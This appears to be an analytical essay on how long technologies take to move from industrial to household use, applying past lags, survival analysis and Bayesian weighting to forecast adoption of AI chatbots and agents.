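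Brooks was much more accurate than the industry he criticised. He collected 20 forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of them had come true.

His biggest error was in the other direction. He wrote in 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the taxis he had expected no earlier than 2032. He doesn't count this as a miss, because people still help the cars remotely. He has a point. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked intersections while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But passengers could already hail a car with no driver, so his date was at least eight years late as a forecast of when the public would get driverless taxis.

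Brooks's predictions that something would happen *by* a certain year are a fairer test of his timing, and several were too optimistic. He expected regular suborbital tourist flights, more than once a week, by 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he conceded that this won't happen, because one of the two companies has paused its flights and the other is still building new vehicles. He had also predicted that a city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, which he now says is unlikely.

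He has been less reliable on AI. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts the large language models behind chatbots as fulfilling that prediction, although they are a form of deep learning. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). But two years later he was writing about "massive investments" in AI.

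Past lags are most useful for rejecting extreme forecasts. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid robot company who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030. If 10,000 households had one at the end of 2026, the number would have to grow about sixfold every year for four years. Brooks was surprised when total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls very fast for a complex technology.

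His dates for home robots will soon be a more demanding test. If 1X delivers its NEO humanoid at the end of 2026 and the robot can handle the steps and clutter of ordinary homes, his date for the expensive version will have been more than three years too late. If the robot can't handle them, his date will still stand, even though people will be able to buy a home humanoid.

### Missing and unfinished cases

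Like most lists of lags, the three product studies are subject to survivorship bias. Kohli and colleagues deliberately studied successful products, partly because data on failures are hard to find. Goodwin and colleagues excluded older products with fewer than five years of sales.

The bias can be large. *Strategic Dynamic Models*, another set of lecture notes, cites research on whether companies benefit from being first in a market. Databases of surviving firms made pioneers look very successful, but Golder and Tellis checked records from the time and found that nearly half of the pioneers had failed.

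Bayus and colleagues argue that the problem is milder in their data because some of their successes looked like failures for years. They say that anyone compiling the list in 1925 would have counted the vacuum cleaner as a failure, which by their dates took off only in 1934. That example is doubtful, because Kohli and colleagues report that vacuum cleaner sales reached a peak in 1929. The point still holds for the dishwasher.

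Leaving out censored cases, such as robots that have not reached homes but still may, causes a related error. The table combines the lags from industrial use to the first home product for the appliances, robots and vehicles discussed so far, plus the computer and the 3D printer.

| Machine | Industrial use | First home product | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 2024 | Not yet delivered | more than 2 |
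| Warehouse picking arm | 2020 | None | more than 6 |
| Microwave oven | 1947 | 1955 | 8 |
| Computer (US) | 1956 | 1974 | 18 |
| Shelf-carrying robot | 2006 | None | more than 20 |
| Dishwasher | 1893 | 1914 | 21 |
| 3D printer | about 1988 | 2009 | 21 |
| Washing machine | by 1880 | 1908 | at least 28 |
| Air conditioner | 1902 | 1932 | 30 |
| Refrigerator | by 1880 | 1913 | at least 33 |
| Driverless vehicle | 1993 | None | at least 33 |
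| Factory robot arm | 1961 | None for chores | at least 65 |

Seven of these machines have reached homes, with a median lag of 21 years. The median excludes the other five, three of which have already gone about 20 years or longer without reaching homes.

The Kaplan–Meier method includes the unfinished cases without assuming when they will end. Each machine stays in the count for as long as its lag is known to have lasted. Each time a home product appears, the method calculates the share of machines still in the count that remain without a home version, then multiplies these shares together.

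No machine reaches homes before year 8 of industrial use. By then the humanoid and the picking arm have dropped out of the count, because neither has been in industrial use for that long. Ten machines remain in year 8, when the microwave oven gets a home version, so the share without one falls to 9/10. The computer, one of the nine left, reaches homes in year 18, which lowers the share to 9/10 × 8/9, or 80%. The shelf-carrying robot drops out after year 20. The dishwasher and the 3D printer reach homes in year 21, when seven machines remain, so the share falls to 80% × 5/7, or 57%.

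| Years since industrial use | Machines still in the count | New home products | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 18 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 21 | 7 | 2 | 57% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 43% |

The washing machine leaves the calculation after year 28 because its exact lag is unknown. The air conditioner reached homes in year 30, bringing the share of machines not yet in homes below half, so the Kaplan–Meier median is 30 years. Counting only machines that reached homes therefore makes the typical lag seem nine years shorter.

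The correction matters less when few cases are unfinished. Four of the 32 products that Kohli and colleagues studied had not yet reached peak sales. Including them with the same method raises the median time to peak from 20 years to only 21.

The 30-year median is very uncertain because it is based on so few machines. A standard 95% range for it starts at 21 years and has no upper limit. A single judgement about what counts as a home product can also change the median. If HERO 1, a home robot from 1982, counts as the household version of the factory arm, the median falls back to 21 years.

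Kaplan–Meier doesn't remove survivorship bias either, because it can't include machines that nobody thought to list. If the turbojet engine, which never reached homes, and one other machine like it were added, the estimated share of machines that had not reached homes after 30 years would be 54%, and it would never fall to half. There are surely more than two such machines, but nobody has compiled a list of them.

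The method also assumes that the unfinished machines have the same prospects as the others had at the same age. That is questionable here because robots face obstacles that the appliances didn't.

Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products*, found that researchers almost always forecast a single number for each year's sales instead of a range. A single-number forecast for the warehouse picking arm would give a 43% chance of a home version by 2041 and leave out the 95% range, which runs from about 11% to 75%.

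## Did AI reach firms or consumers first?

Whether AI reached firms or consumers first depends on which technologies we count as AI. Consumers took up chatbots faster than firms did, whereas firms were faster to adopt most of the machines above. But banks and other companies had already used other kinds of AI for decades, and the heaviest paid use of AI agents so far seems to be in software development.

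### Karpathy's reversal

In April 2025 Karpathy argued that the large language models behind chatbots had reversed the usual path of a new technology. He said electricity, computers, flight, the internet and GPS had started with governments or armed forces, then spread to companies and finally to individuals. They took that route because new technologies are usually scarce, expensive and hard to use without training. ChatGPT had none of these barriers, and 400 million people were using it every week.

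His main reason is that the models know a fair amount about almost everything, but their knowledge is shallow and they make mistakes. A company already employs lawyers, programmers and analysts, so a chatbot mostly helps it do its existing work a little better. Most people are experts in one field at best, so the same chatbot lets them do things they couldn't do at all, such as write an app or make sense of a contract. He also thought that complicated computer systems, retraining, bureaucracy and internal politics would slow companies down.

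This is a claim about who benefits most, and user numbers can only test the narrower claim that individuals adopted chatbots first.

Karpathy also said the reversal might end if money could buy much better AI, because he expected large organisations would then use their resources to get ahead. In early 2025 nobody could pay for a much better chatbot than the one everyone else had, and Bill Gates was using the same model as the general public.

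### What counts as the technology

Banks were using neural networks to flag suspicious card payments in the early 1990s, and by the end of that decade similar networks were reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. Later, online shops used machine learning to rank products, and factories used it to spot defects. These systems affected consumers whenever they paid by card or searched for something, but consumers didn't operate the software themselves. According to the European Data Portal, 7.7% of EU businesses already used some form of AI in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

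Firms got even large language models before consumers did. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020, and within a year developers had built more than 300 applications on it. The company released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and a version of it for large companies in August 2023.

Consumers therefore got AI about thirty years after firms if we count from card fraud detection to ChatGPT, and a little over two years after if we count only large language models. They got chatbots nine months before firms did. The lag for computers also depends on what we count, since hobbyists were the first to buy microcomputers but firms had owned larger computers for decades. Chatbots are the fairest test of Karpathy's claim because individuals and firms use much the same product.

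### Trying it, using it weekly and using it for hours

More than half of working-age Americans now use generative AI, meaning chatbots and similar systems that produce text, images or code. But they spend only a small share of their working time on it.

| Measure (United States) | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | August 2026 | 60.8% |
| Adults who use AI at least six days a week | August 2026 | 19% |
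| Workers who use generative AI for work | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | November 2025 | 35.2% |
| Workers who used it for work daily in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
| Share of all work hours that people spend using it | August 2026 | 5.3% |

Most of these figures are from a repeated national survey. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* has its latest results, and the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the weekly and daily figures for work. The near-daily figure is from a separate poll, which Edelman describes in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

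The 5.3% of work hours spent using generative AI comes to about two hours per worker in a 40-hour week. The 40.5% who use it for work spend about five hours a week on it, if they work the same hours as everyone else. The survey's estimate of the time saved is 2.1% of all work hours, or about 50 minutes per worker.

Use of generative AI at work may have stopped growing for now. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2% of workers used it for their jobs in May 2026, for 6.3% of all work hours. Both figures were lower in August, when the share of workers was back to its November 2025 level. The drop could be due to sampling error or the summer holidays. Over roughly the same period, Edelman found that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% to 19%. Both trends could be real if people who already used AI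 started using it more often outside work.

Personal use of generative AI was more common than work use in every comparison, though the gap in the EU may be small. Allen reports that in November 2025 about 50% of American adults used generative AI outside work and about 41% of workers used it for their jobs. A year earlier the shares were about 40% and 31%. In the EU, BCCCI's *32.7% of EU people used generative AI tools in 2025*, a repost of official statistics, gives 25.1% for personal purposes and 15.1% for work. But both EU figures are shares of everyone aged 16 to 74, including people without jobs. If roughly two thirds of that group work, about 23% of workers used generative AI for work, which is close to the share of people who used it for personal purposes.

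The gap is larger in OpenAI's own data. In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists reported that 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% in June 2024. Their study counts messages rather than people, and it understates work use because it leaves out the versions of ChatGPT that companies buy for their staff. Still, it suggests that personal use was growing faster than work use among people with ordinary accounts.

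### How many firms use AI?

Estimates for American firms at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, and both figures could be right.

The lower figure is from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18%, but only because the bureau had changed its question from whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in any business function. Under the broader wording, the share grew from 17.3% in November 2025 to 25.0% on November 1, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

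The question changed again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that after an executive order the bureau began asking businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new wording seems to have made little difference, since the share of businesses reporting use was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% just after.

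According to Census figures, a fifth of American firms were using AI by May 2026. About 40% of adults were already using generative AI outside work in November 2024, so individuals reached one-fifth adoption at least a year and a half before firms did. This supports Karpathy's view that AI reached individuals first.

However, the Census figures give a corner shop with two employees the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen cites a survey of executives in which firms that use AI employ 78% of the workforce and firms that use language models employ 54%. The latter share is slightly above the share of adults who used generative AI outside work in the same month. If we weight firms by number of employees,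 the reversal that Karpathy described had more or less disappeared by the end of 2025.

A large firm also reports using AI if only one department does, so the 54% is closer to a measure of access than of use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The Census working paper found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls its use among workers "widespread but shallow", because in most tasks fewer than half of the people doing the task use it.

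These findings fit Kapoor's prediction in *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* that organisations would struggle to work AI into their routines even as the models improved. He was less accurate about how fast adoption would grow. Allen calculates that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which is fast compared with the spread of factory robots or dishwashers.

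Some employees started using AI before their employers did. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm reported no use of its own. iPhones entered many companies in the same way. Some other firms use AI in a business function that none of their workers deal with directly.

Firms whose main business is handling information use AI much more than other firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance in May 2026, but only about 14% in retail. Among firms with at least 250 employees, AI use averaged 40.7% in the surveys up to early October, according to Willison.

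### When did AI agents arrive?

AI agents carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, and the first ones for consumers could do only a few kinds. Google demonstrated Duplex, which phones restaurants to book tables, in May 2018 and released it to some phone owners later that year. In 2019 it added a version that filled in web forms to rent cars and buy cinema tickets, which it shut down in 2022. If Duplex counts as an agent, consumers had agents years before programmers did. But Google had to prepare it for each kind of booking, much as engineers set up a factory robot for one job.

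Agents for a wider range of tasks came later.

| Date | Agent | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Adept shows ACT-1, which operates websites from typed requests | Demonstration |
| March 2024 | Cognition shows Devin, which writes and tests software | Demonstration |
| December 2024 | Devin goes on general sale at $500 a month | Software teams |
| January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator, which uses a web browser | Subscribers paying $200 a month |
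| February 2025 | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code | Programmers |
| April 2025 | Amazon tests "Buy for Me", which buys from other shops' websites | Some American shoppers |
| July 2025 | OpenAI adds an agent to ChatGPT | Subscribers paying $20 a month |
| January 2026 | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Cowork | Office workers |

Firms probably weren't using Devin routinely when it first went on sale. In January 2025, researchers at Answer.AI, a small laboratory, reported that it had succeeded at only 3 of the 20 tasks they gave it. General Electric's first computer also took about two years to become useful. A safer date for the first industrial use of coding agents is sometime in 2025.

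Operator went on sale in January 2025, so the lag from industrial use to the first consumer product was roughly zero. For the seven machines that went from industry to homes, the median lag was 21 years. Software companies can launch a consumer version almost at once because they don't have to build a smaller or cheaper machine.

### Are software firms ahead?

Launch dates give little idea of who uses agents, and the main official surveys don't separate agents from chatbots. In a 2025 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow, 31% of developers said they used agents at work, and 14% used them daily. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for households.

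In late 2025, a study by Perplexity, which makes a web browser with a built-in agent, found that 55% of requests to the agent were for personal purposes, 30% for professional ones and 16% for education. The users had chosen a new kind of browser, so the study gives some idea of what early users wanted but can't show how common such agents are.

The best evidence that software came first is what customers pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the accounts, reports that people on Anthropic's plan for large companies who didn't use Claude Code, its programming tool, spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month.

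Karpathy's condition for the end of the reversal therefore seems to be at least partly met. A company can get more done by spending more, because it can set agents to work on hundreds of tasks at once, whereas extra spending buys a chatbot user little because one person can only read so many answers in a day.

Programming also suits agents for the same reasons car plants suited early robots. A software firm controls its own code, can run automatic tests on the agent's work, and can go back to an earlier version if something breaks. Shopping agents have to work on other companies' websites, and those companies may not want them there. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over its agent's purchases on Amazon's site.

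Coding agents have since led to agents for other work fairly quickly. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, came 11 months after Claude Code and had faster early adoption. We would expect some of that faster adoption because Anthropic had far more customers by then.

In September 2026, 19 months after the first preview of Claude Code, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot, so that a user can ask a question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation. If other companies do the same, hundreds of millions of people could have an agent without choosing one, and the number with access will be a poor measure of adoption. The number of tasks people hand over each week would be a better measure for forecasters to track.

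So far, agents have followed the older order in how heavily people use them, with software firms ahead of other offices, but not in when they launched. How far households are behind is still unclear because there is little data on them.

### What revenue can show

Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by 47% that quarter, after growing by 144% in the previous one. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, so use grew faster than revenue.

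Most of this money comes from businesses. 华尔街见闻 reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage fees, paid mainly by companies, and 20% from subscriptions. Some of those subscriptions are company plans, so individual subscribers must have provided less than a fifth of revenue. More than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier.

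Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $8 billion. Its revenue is therefore good evidence that some firms use AI heavily, but not that the typical firm does. Some customers also build Claude into products they sell to the public, so part of this business spending pays for consumer use. Anthropic has concentrated on programmers and companies, while OpenAI built its business around ChatGPT, so Anthropic's accounts make AI look more like an industrial product than it is overall.

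Low prices could also have inflated demand if Anthropic were selling far below cost. But its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter was only about 3% of revenue, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter. Losses that small don't suggest that customers would leave if they had to pay the full cost.

### What jobs can show

If firms were replacing people with AI, customer service is one of the first places we would expect to see it. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* finds that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing.

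That comparison makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out changes specific to call centres, such as better websites or apps. Employment peaked a year before Devin went on sale, so general-purpose agents can't have started the decline, though they may be adding to it now. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

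Other reports show growth instead. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) says that outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call centre employment is rising fast. The reports may disagree partly because they count different jobs, since the Philippine figure includes information technology and other office services. Revelio Labs also found that the decline began in rich countries, and companies that close a call centre in Ohio may open a smaller one in Manila.

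Payroll records give a more precise picture for the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data up to September 2025 from the country's largest payroll software provider. They found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations stayed stable. The result held when they excluded technology firms and when they controlled for company-wide shocks.

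Yet firms report that AI has had almost no effect on employment. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of businesses told Census interviewers in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effects on jobs so far appear small and mixed.

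The two findings are compatible. If young workers in exposed jobs make up 3% of a company's staff, cutting their number by 16% reduces total employment by about 0.5%, or one person in 200. A manager could easily attribute that to ordinary turnover and tell the Census Bureau that nothing had changed.

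## Can past lags narrow forecasts of AI agent use?

Past lags can narrow forecasts for agents that make regulated decisions or do physical work. They help much less with agents that work on a computer, because those agents reached firms and consumers at almost the same time. A fifth of American households will use computer-based agents by about 2043 if the agents spread as home computers did, or by about 2027 if they spread as chatbots did. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI will change things is about which comparison is right.

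### The case for decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known argument for the slower comparison. In it, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, not because they expect its effects to be small.

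Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages. They call the last one diffusion, but "reorganisation" is clearer here because they mean the changes that firms, laws and habits need once people have started using a technology. Narayanan's World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives examples, measures and limits on speed along these lines.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
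|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Experiments on whether users do better | Unreliability |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Reorganisation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Company structures, laws, norms |

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

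Later stages can also hold up earlier ones. Developers can't fix the failures of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents until those failures occur in real conditions. Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* how developers have to wait for that experience to build up, and how people may not want to be the test subjects. A company's way of doing things is often unwritten, so a model can't learn it from the internet.

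Safety concerns slow the most consequential uses. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, a summary and critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, quotes its example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in fields like this, use lags invention by decades.

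Finally, they argue that the largest gains come only after organisations change how they work, which also takes decades. Their main historical example is the electrification of factories.

These premises fit much of the history of machines, from General Electric's first computer to warehouse picking arms. But the conclusion is about large effects on society, which can come long after a technology is in most homes. Agents could spread quickly and still take decades to transform the economy.

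### What delayed the electric factory

Electric power reached factories in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity growth didn't speed up until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper that people still cite in arguments about computers and AI.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. Buteau notes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this swap brought almost no measurable gain in productivity. The swap also made the equipment harder to keep running, and Newport writes in *On the Dynamo and Email* that many owners stayed with steam.

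The gains came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the source of power. David and Gavin Wright found that productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1% a year between 1919 and 1929. The later rate doubles productivity in about 14 years, rather than about 47.

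The forty-year delay had at least two causes. Owners had to replace buildings and machinery that lasted for decades, and they had to work out a better layout. A company that adopts AI agents still has to work out how to reorganize its work, but it can skip most of the rebuilding. If waiting for old buildings to wear out caused half the delay, the equivalent lag for agents would be twenty years. The half is only a guess, and the forecast depends heavily on it.

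The delay for electric factories is also measured by when productivity rose, rather than by how many users had adopted the technology. It is therefore a better precedent for when agents will show up in economic statistics than for when a fifth of households will have one.

### Is software different?

Anthropic (2025) argues that AI spreads unusually fast because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. It contrasts this with electricity, which took more than thirty years to spread from cities to farm households because farms had to wait for power lines. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about infrastructure is hard to dispute.

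Narayanan and Kapoor replied to this kind of argument in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They agree that companies can now give hundreds of millions of people a new capability almost at once, which probably speeds up adoption slightly. But they argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because access doesn't show how many people use something, for how long, or for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

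That example is also evidence that adoption can speed up. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began switching to a thinking model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this raised use dramatically. The product change removed the obstacle without users having to learn anything. Dishwasher manufacturers could not have done the same, because their machines needed more hot water than many homes had.

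They also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, because the chart leaves out what came next. By their account, ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. But it had 400 million weekly users by early 2025, so growth hadn't stalled.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about intensity of use has held up better. The original essay compared generative AI, which 40% of American adults used within two years of the first mass-market product, with the personal computer, which 20% used within three years. They argued that this comparison overstated the speed of AI adoption, because a computer cost far more and its owners may have used it for more hours. In August 2024, people spent between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours using generative AI. The share has since risen to 5.3%, faster than the essay's tone suggested, but it is still a small part of the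 working week.

#### Can agents install themselves?

Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI agents may be able to do some of the work of fitting themselves into a company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that very capable systems might adapt to each organisation and learn on the job. Newman similarly suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies.

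Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better system doesn't remove them. They point to American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't causing the delay.

Both sides can be right about different parts of the same project. Suppose a company needs 24 months to introduce an agent: 10 to connect it to old software and 14 for approvals, contracts and retraining. If agents do the technical part ten times as fast, the project takes 15 months, and even faster agents could save at most one more month. The other 14 months remain partly because an agent can't accept legal responsibility for its work.

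Some organisations need fewer approvals and less retraining to adopt AI. Newman suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies willing to break rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, might adopt it first and force others to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns will and should limit this. Competition seems more likely to speed up adoption in marketing or software than in hospitals, where start-ups also need a licence.

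#### Will better models overtake the delays?

Agents keep improving while people decide whether to use them. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can. If a model can't do a task, developers can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

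This is a serious argument about where AI ends up, but it doesn't establish how fast it gets there. Even an agent that could do any job would need customers, permissions and computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't base their forecast on capabilities stalling. They wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis.

That makes their view hard to test with benchmarks, although evidence about use can still count against it. They didn't attach probabilities to their predictions, and "decades" could mean any period of twenty years or more. But they have said that if they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

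#### What changed in 2026

Narayanan now states more prominently what could overturn the argument. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor wrote that the argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and said only in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that repeatedly improves itself.

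He has also changed how he describes software work. The original essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest. In the keynote, he said AI capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very quickly, and that his own field was having to adapt before law or journalism. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

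This claim is narrower than the one from 2025, but he has not retreated from the earlier claim. In October he was still defending the comparison with older technologies, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). The historian of technology Lee Vinsel went further in November, saying in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

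### How much the reference class matters

A forecaster who can't decide between the two comparisons can give each a weight and update the weights as evidence comes in. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

Suppose agents will spread either like household machines or like popular software, and a forecaster thinks the two equally likely. The forecaster then estimates the chance that a tenth of American households, about 13 million, will use an agent within three years. If that chance is 5% if agents spread like machines and 50% if they spread like software, the overall chance is 27.5%, the average of the two.

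If a tenth of households do use agents by then, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the spread is software-like:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.25 / 0.275 ≈ 91%

The forecast depends strongly on the starting weight.

| Starting weight on software-like spread | Chance of a tenth of households in three years | New weight if it happens | New weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
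| 20% | 14% | 71% | 12% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 91% | 34% |
| 80% | 41% | 98% | 68% |

Raising the starting weight on software-like spread from 20% to 80% almost triples the forecast, without any new facts about agents. Fast adoption would also be stronger evidence than slow adoption. It would multiply the odds of software-like over machine-like spread by ten, while slow adoption would only roughly halve them, because plenty of software never reaches a tenth of households.

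The 5% figure may be too low, because some machines, such as televisions, have spread very quickly. If it were 20%, seeing a tenth of households adopt agents would raise the probability that agents spread like software from 50% to only 71%.

The definition of using an agent matters even more. Because popular chatbots have agents built in, a count of everyone with access would probably pass the threshold whichever comparison was right. A better test is whether someone in the household gives an agent a multi-step task at least once a week and lets it finish.

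Few technologies fit neatly into one of these two groups. When Goodwin and colleagues forecast electronics sales, averaging several past products worked better than choosing the most similar one. That is a reason to give both comparisons some weight, even if one seems clearly better.

### Four kinds of work, four forecasts

"Agent use" covers activities with different obstacles, so no single lag fits them all. These forecasts start from the closest past cases and apply to the United States.

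| Kind of use | Past cases | Lag-based forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Chatbots | Already well past a fifth of adults |
| Delegated computer tasks | Chatbots, home computers | A fifth of households between 2027 and 2043 |
| Regulated decisions | Driverless taxis | Routine in about a dozen places by 2032 |
| Physical work | Five appliances, home computers | A fifth of households by about 2052, or 2038 with very fast growth |

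#### Advice

Most working-age adults already ask AI for some kind of help, so there is no industrial lag left to use in forecasting when they will start. How often they will use it is still uncertain. Near-daily use had reached 19% of adults by August 2026, so it will very probably pass 20% in 2027, if it hasn't already. Forecasters can extend that trend without using lags from earlier technologies such as refrigerators.

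#### Delegated computer tasks

The first consumer agent for general web tasks went on sale in January 2025. Chatbots took less than two years from launch to reach more than a fifth of adults, and home computers took 18 years to reach more than a fifth of households. If agents spread at a pace between these two, they would reach a similar share sometime from 2027 to 2043, a range too wide to be of much use.

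Unlike early home computers, agents take up no space and cost little or nothing beyond a subscription that many people already pay. But an agent's mistake, such as buying the wrong flight, can do more harm than a chatbot's bad answer, which wastes a minute. A starting weight of about 80% on agents spreading like software seems reasonable. Because agents now come inside popular chatbots, their chance of reaching a tenth of households in three years under that comparison might be 70% instead of 50%. The overall forecast then becomes 57% by the end of 2029, using the stricter test of weekly use. Someone who trusts the comparison with machines more could defend a forecast half as high.

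Limited computing power could slow the growth of agent use. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall. Newer chips explain much of the difference, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Three years of growth would multiply capacity by 97 at 4.6-fold a year, or by about 18 at 2.6-fold a year.

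Each user is also likely to want more computing, which would use up some of the growth in capacity at either rate. If the computing each user needs triples every year, 4.6-fold growth in capacity leaves room for about 50% more users a year, but at 2.6-fold growth the number of users would have to fall. Models that do the same work with less computing would ease the limit, and Epoch AI's measure of capacity doesn't capture all of those savings.

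Supply was already short in 2026. In *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, Tunguz quotes Alphabet's chief executive calling the company "supply constrained" in the second quarter. Amazon's chief executive expected his company to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027.

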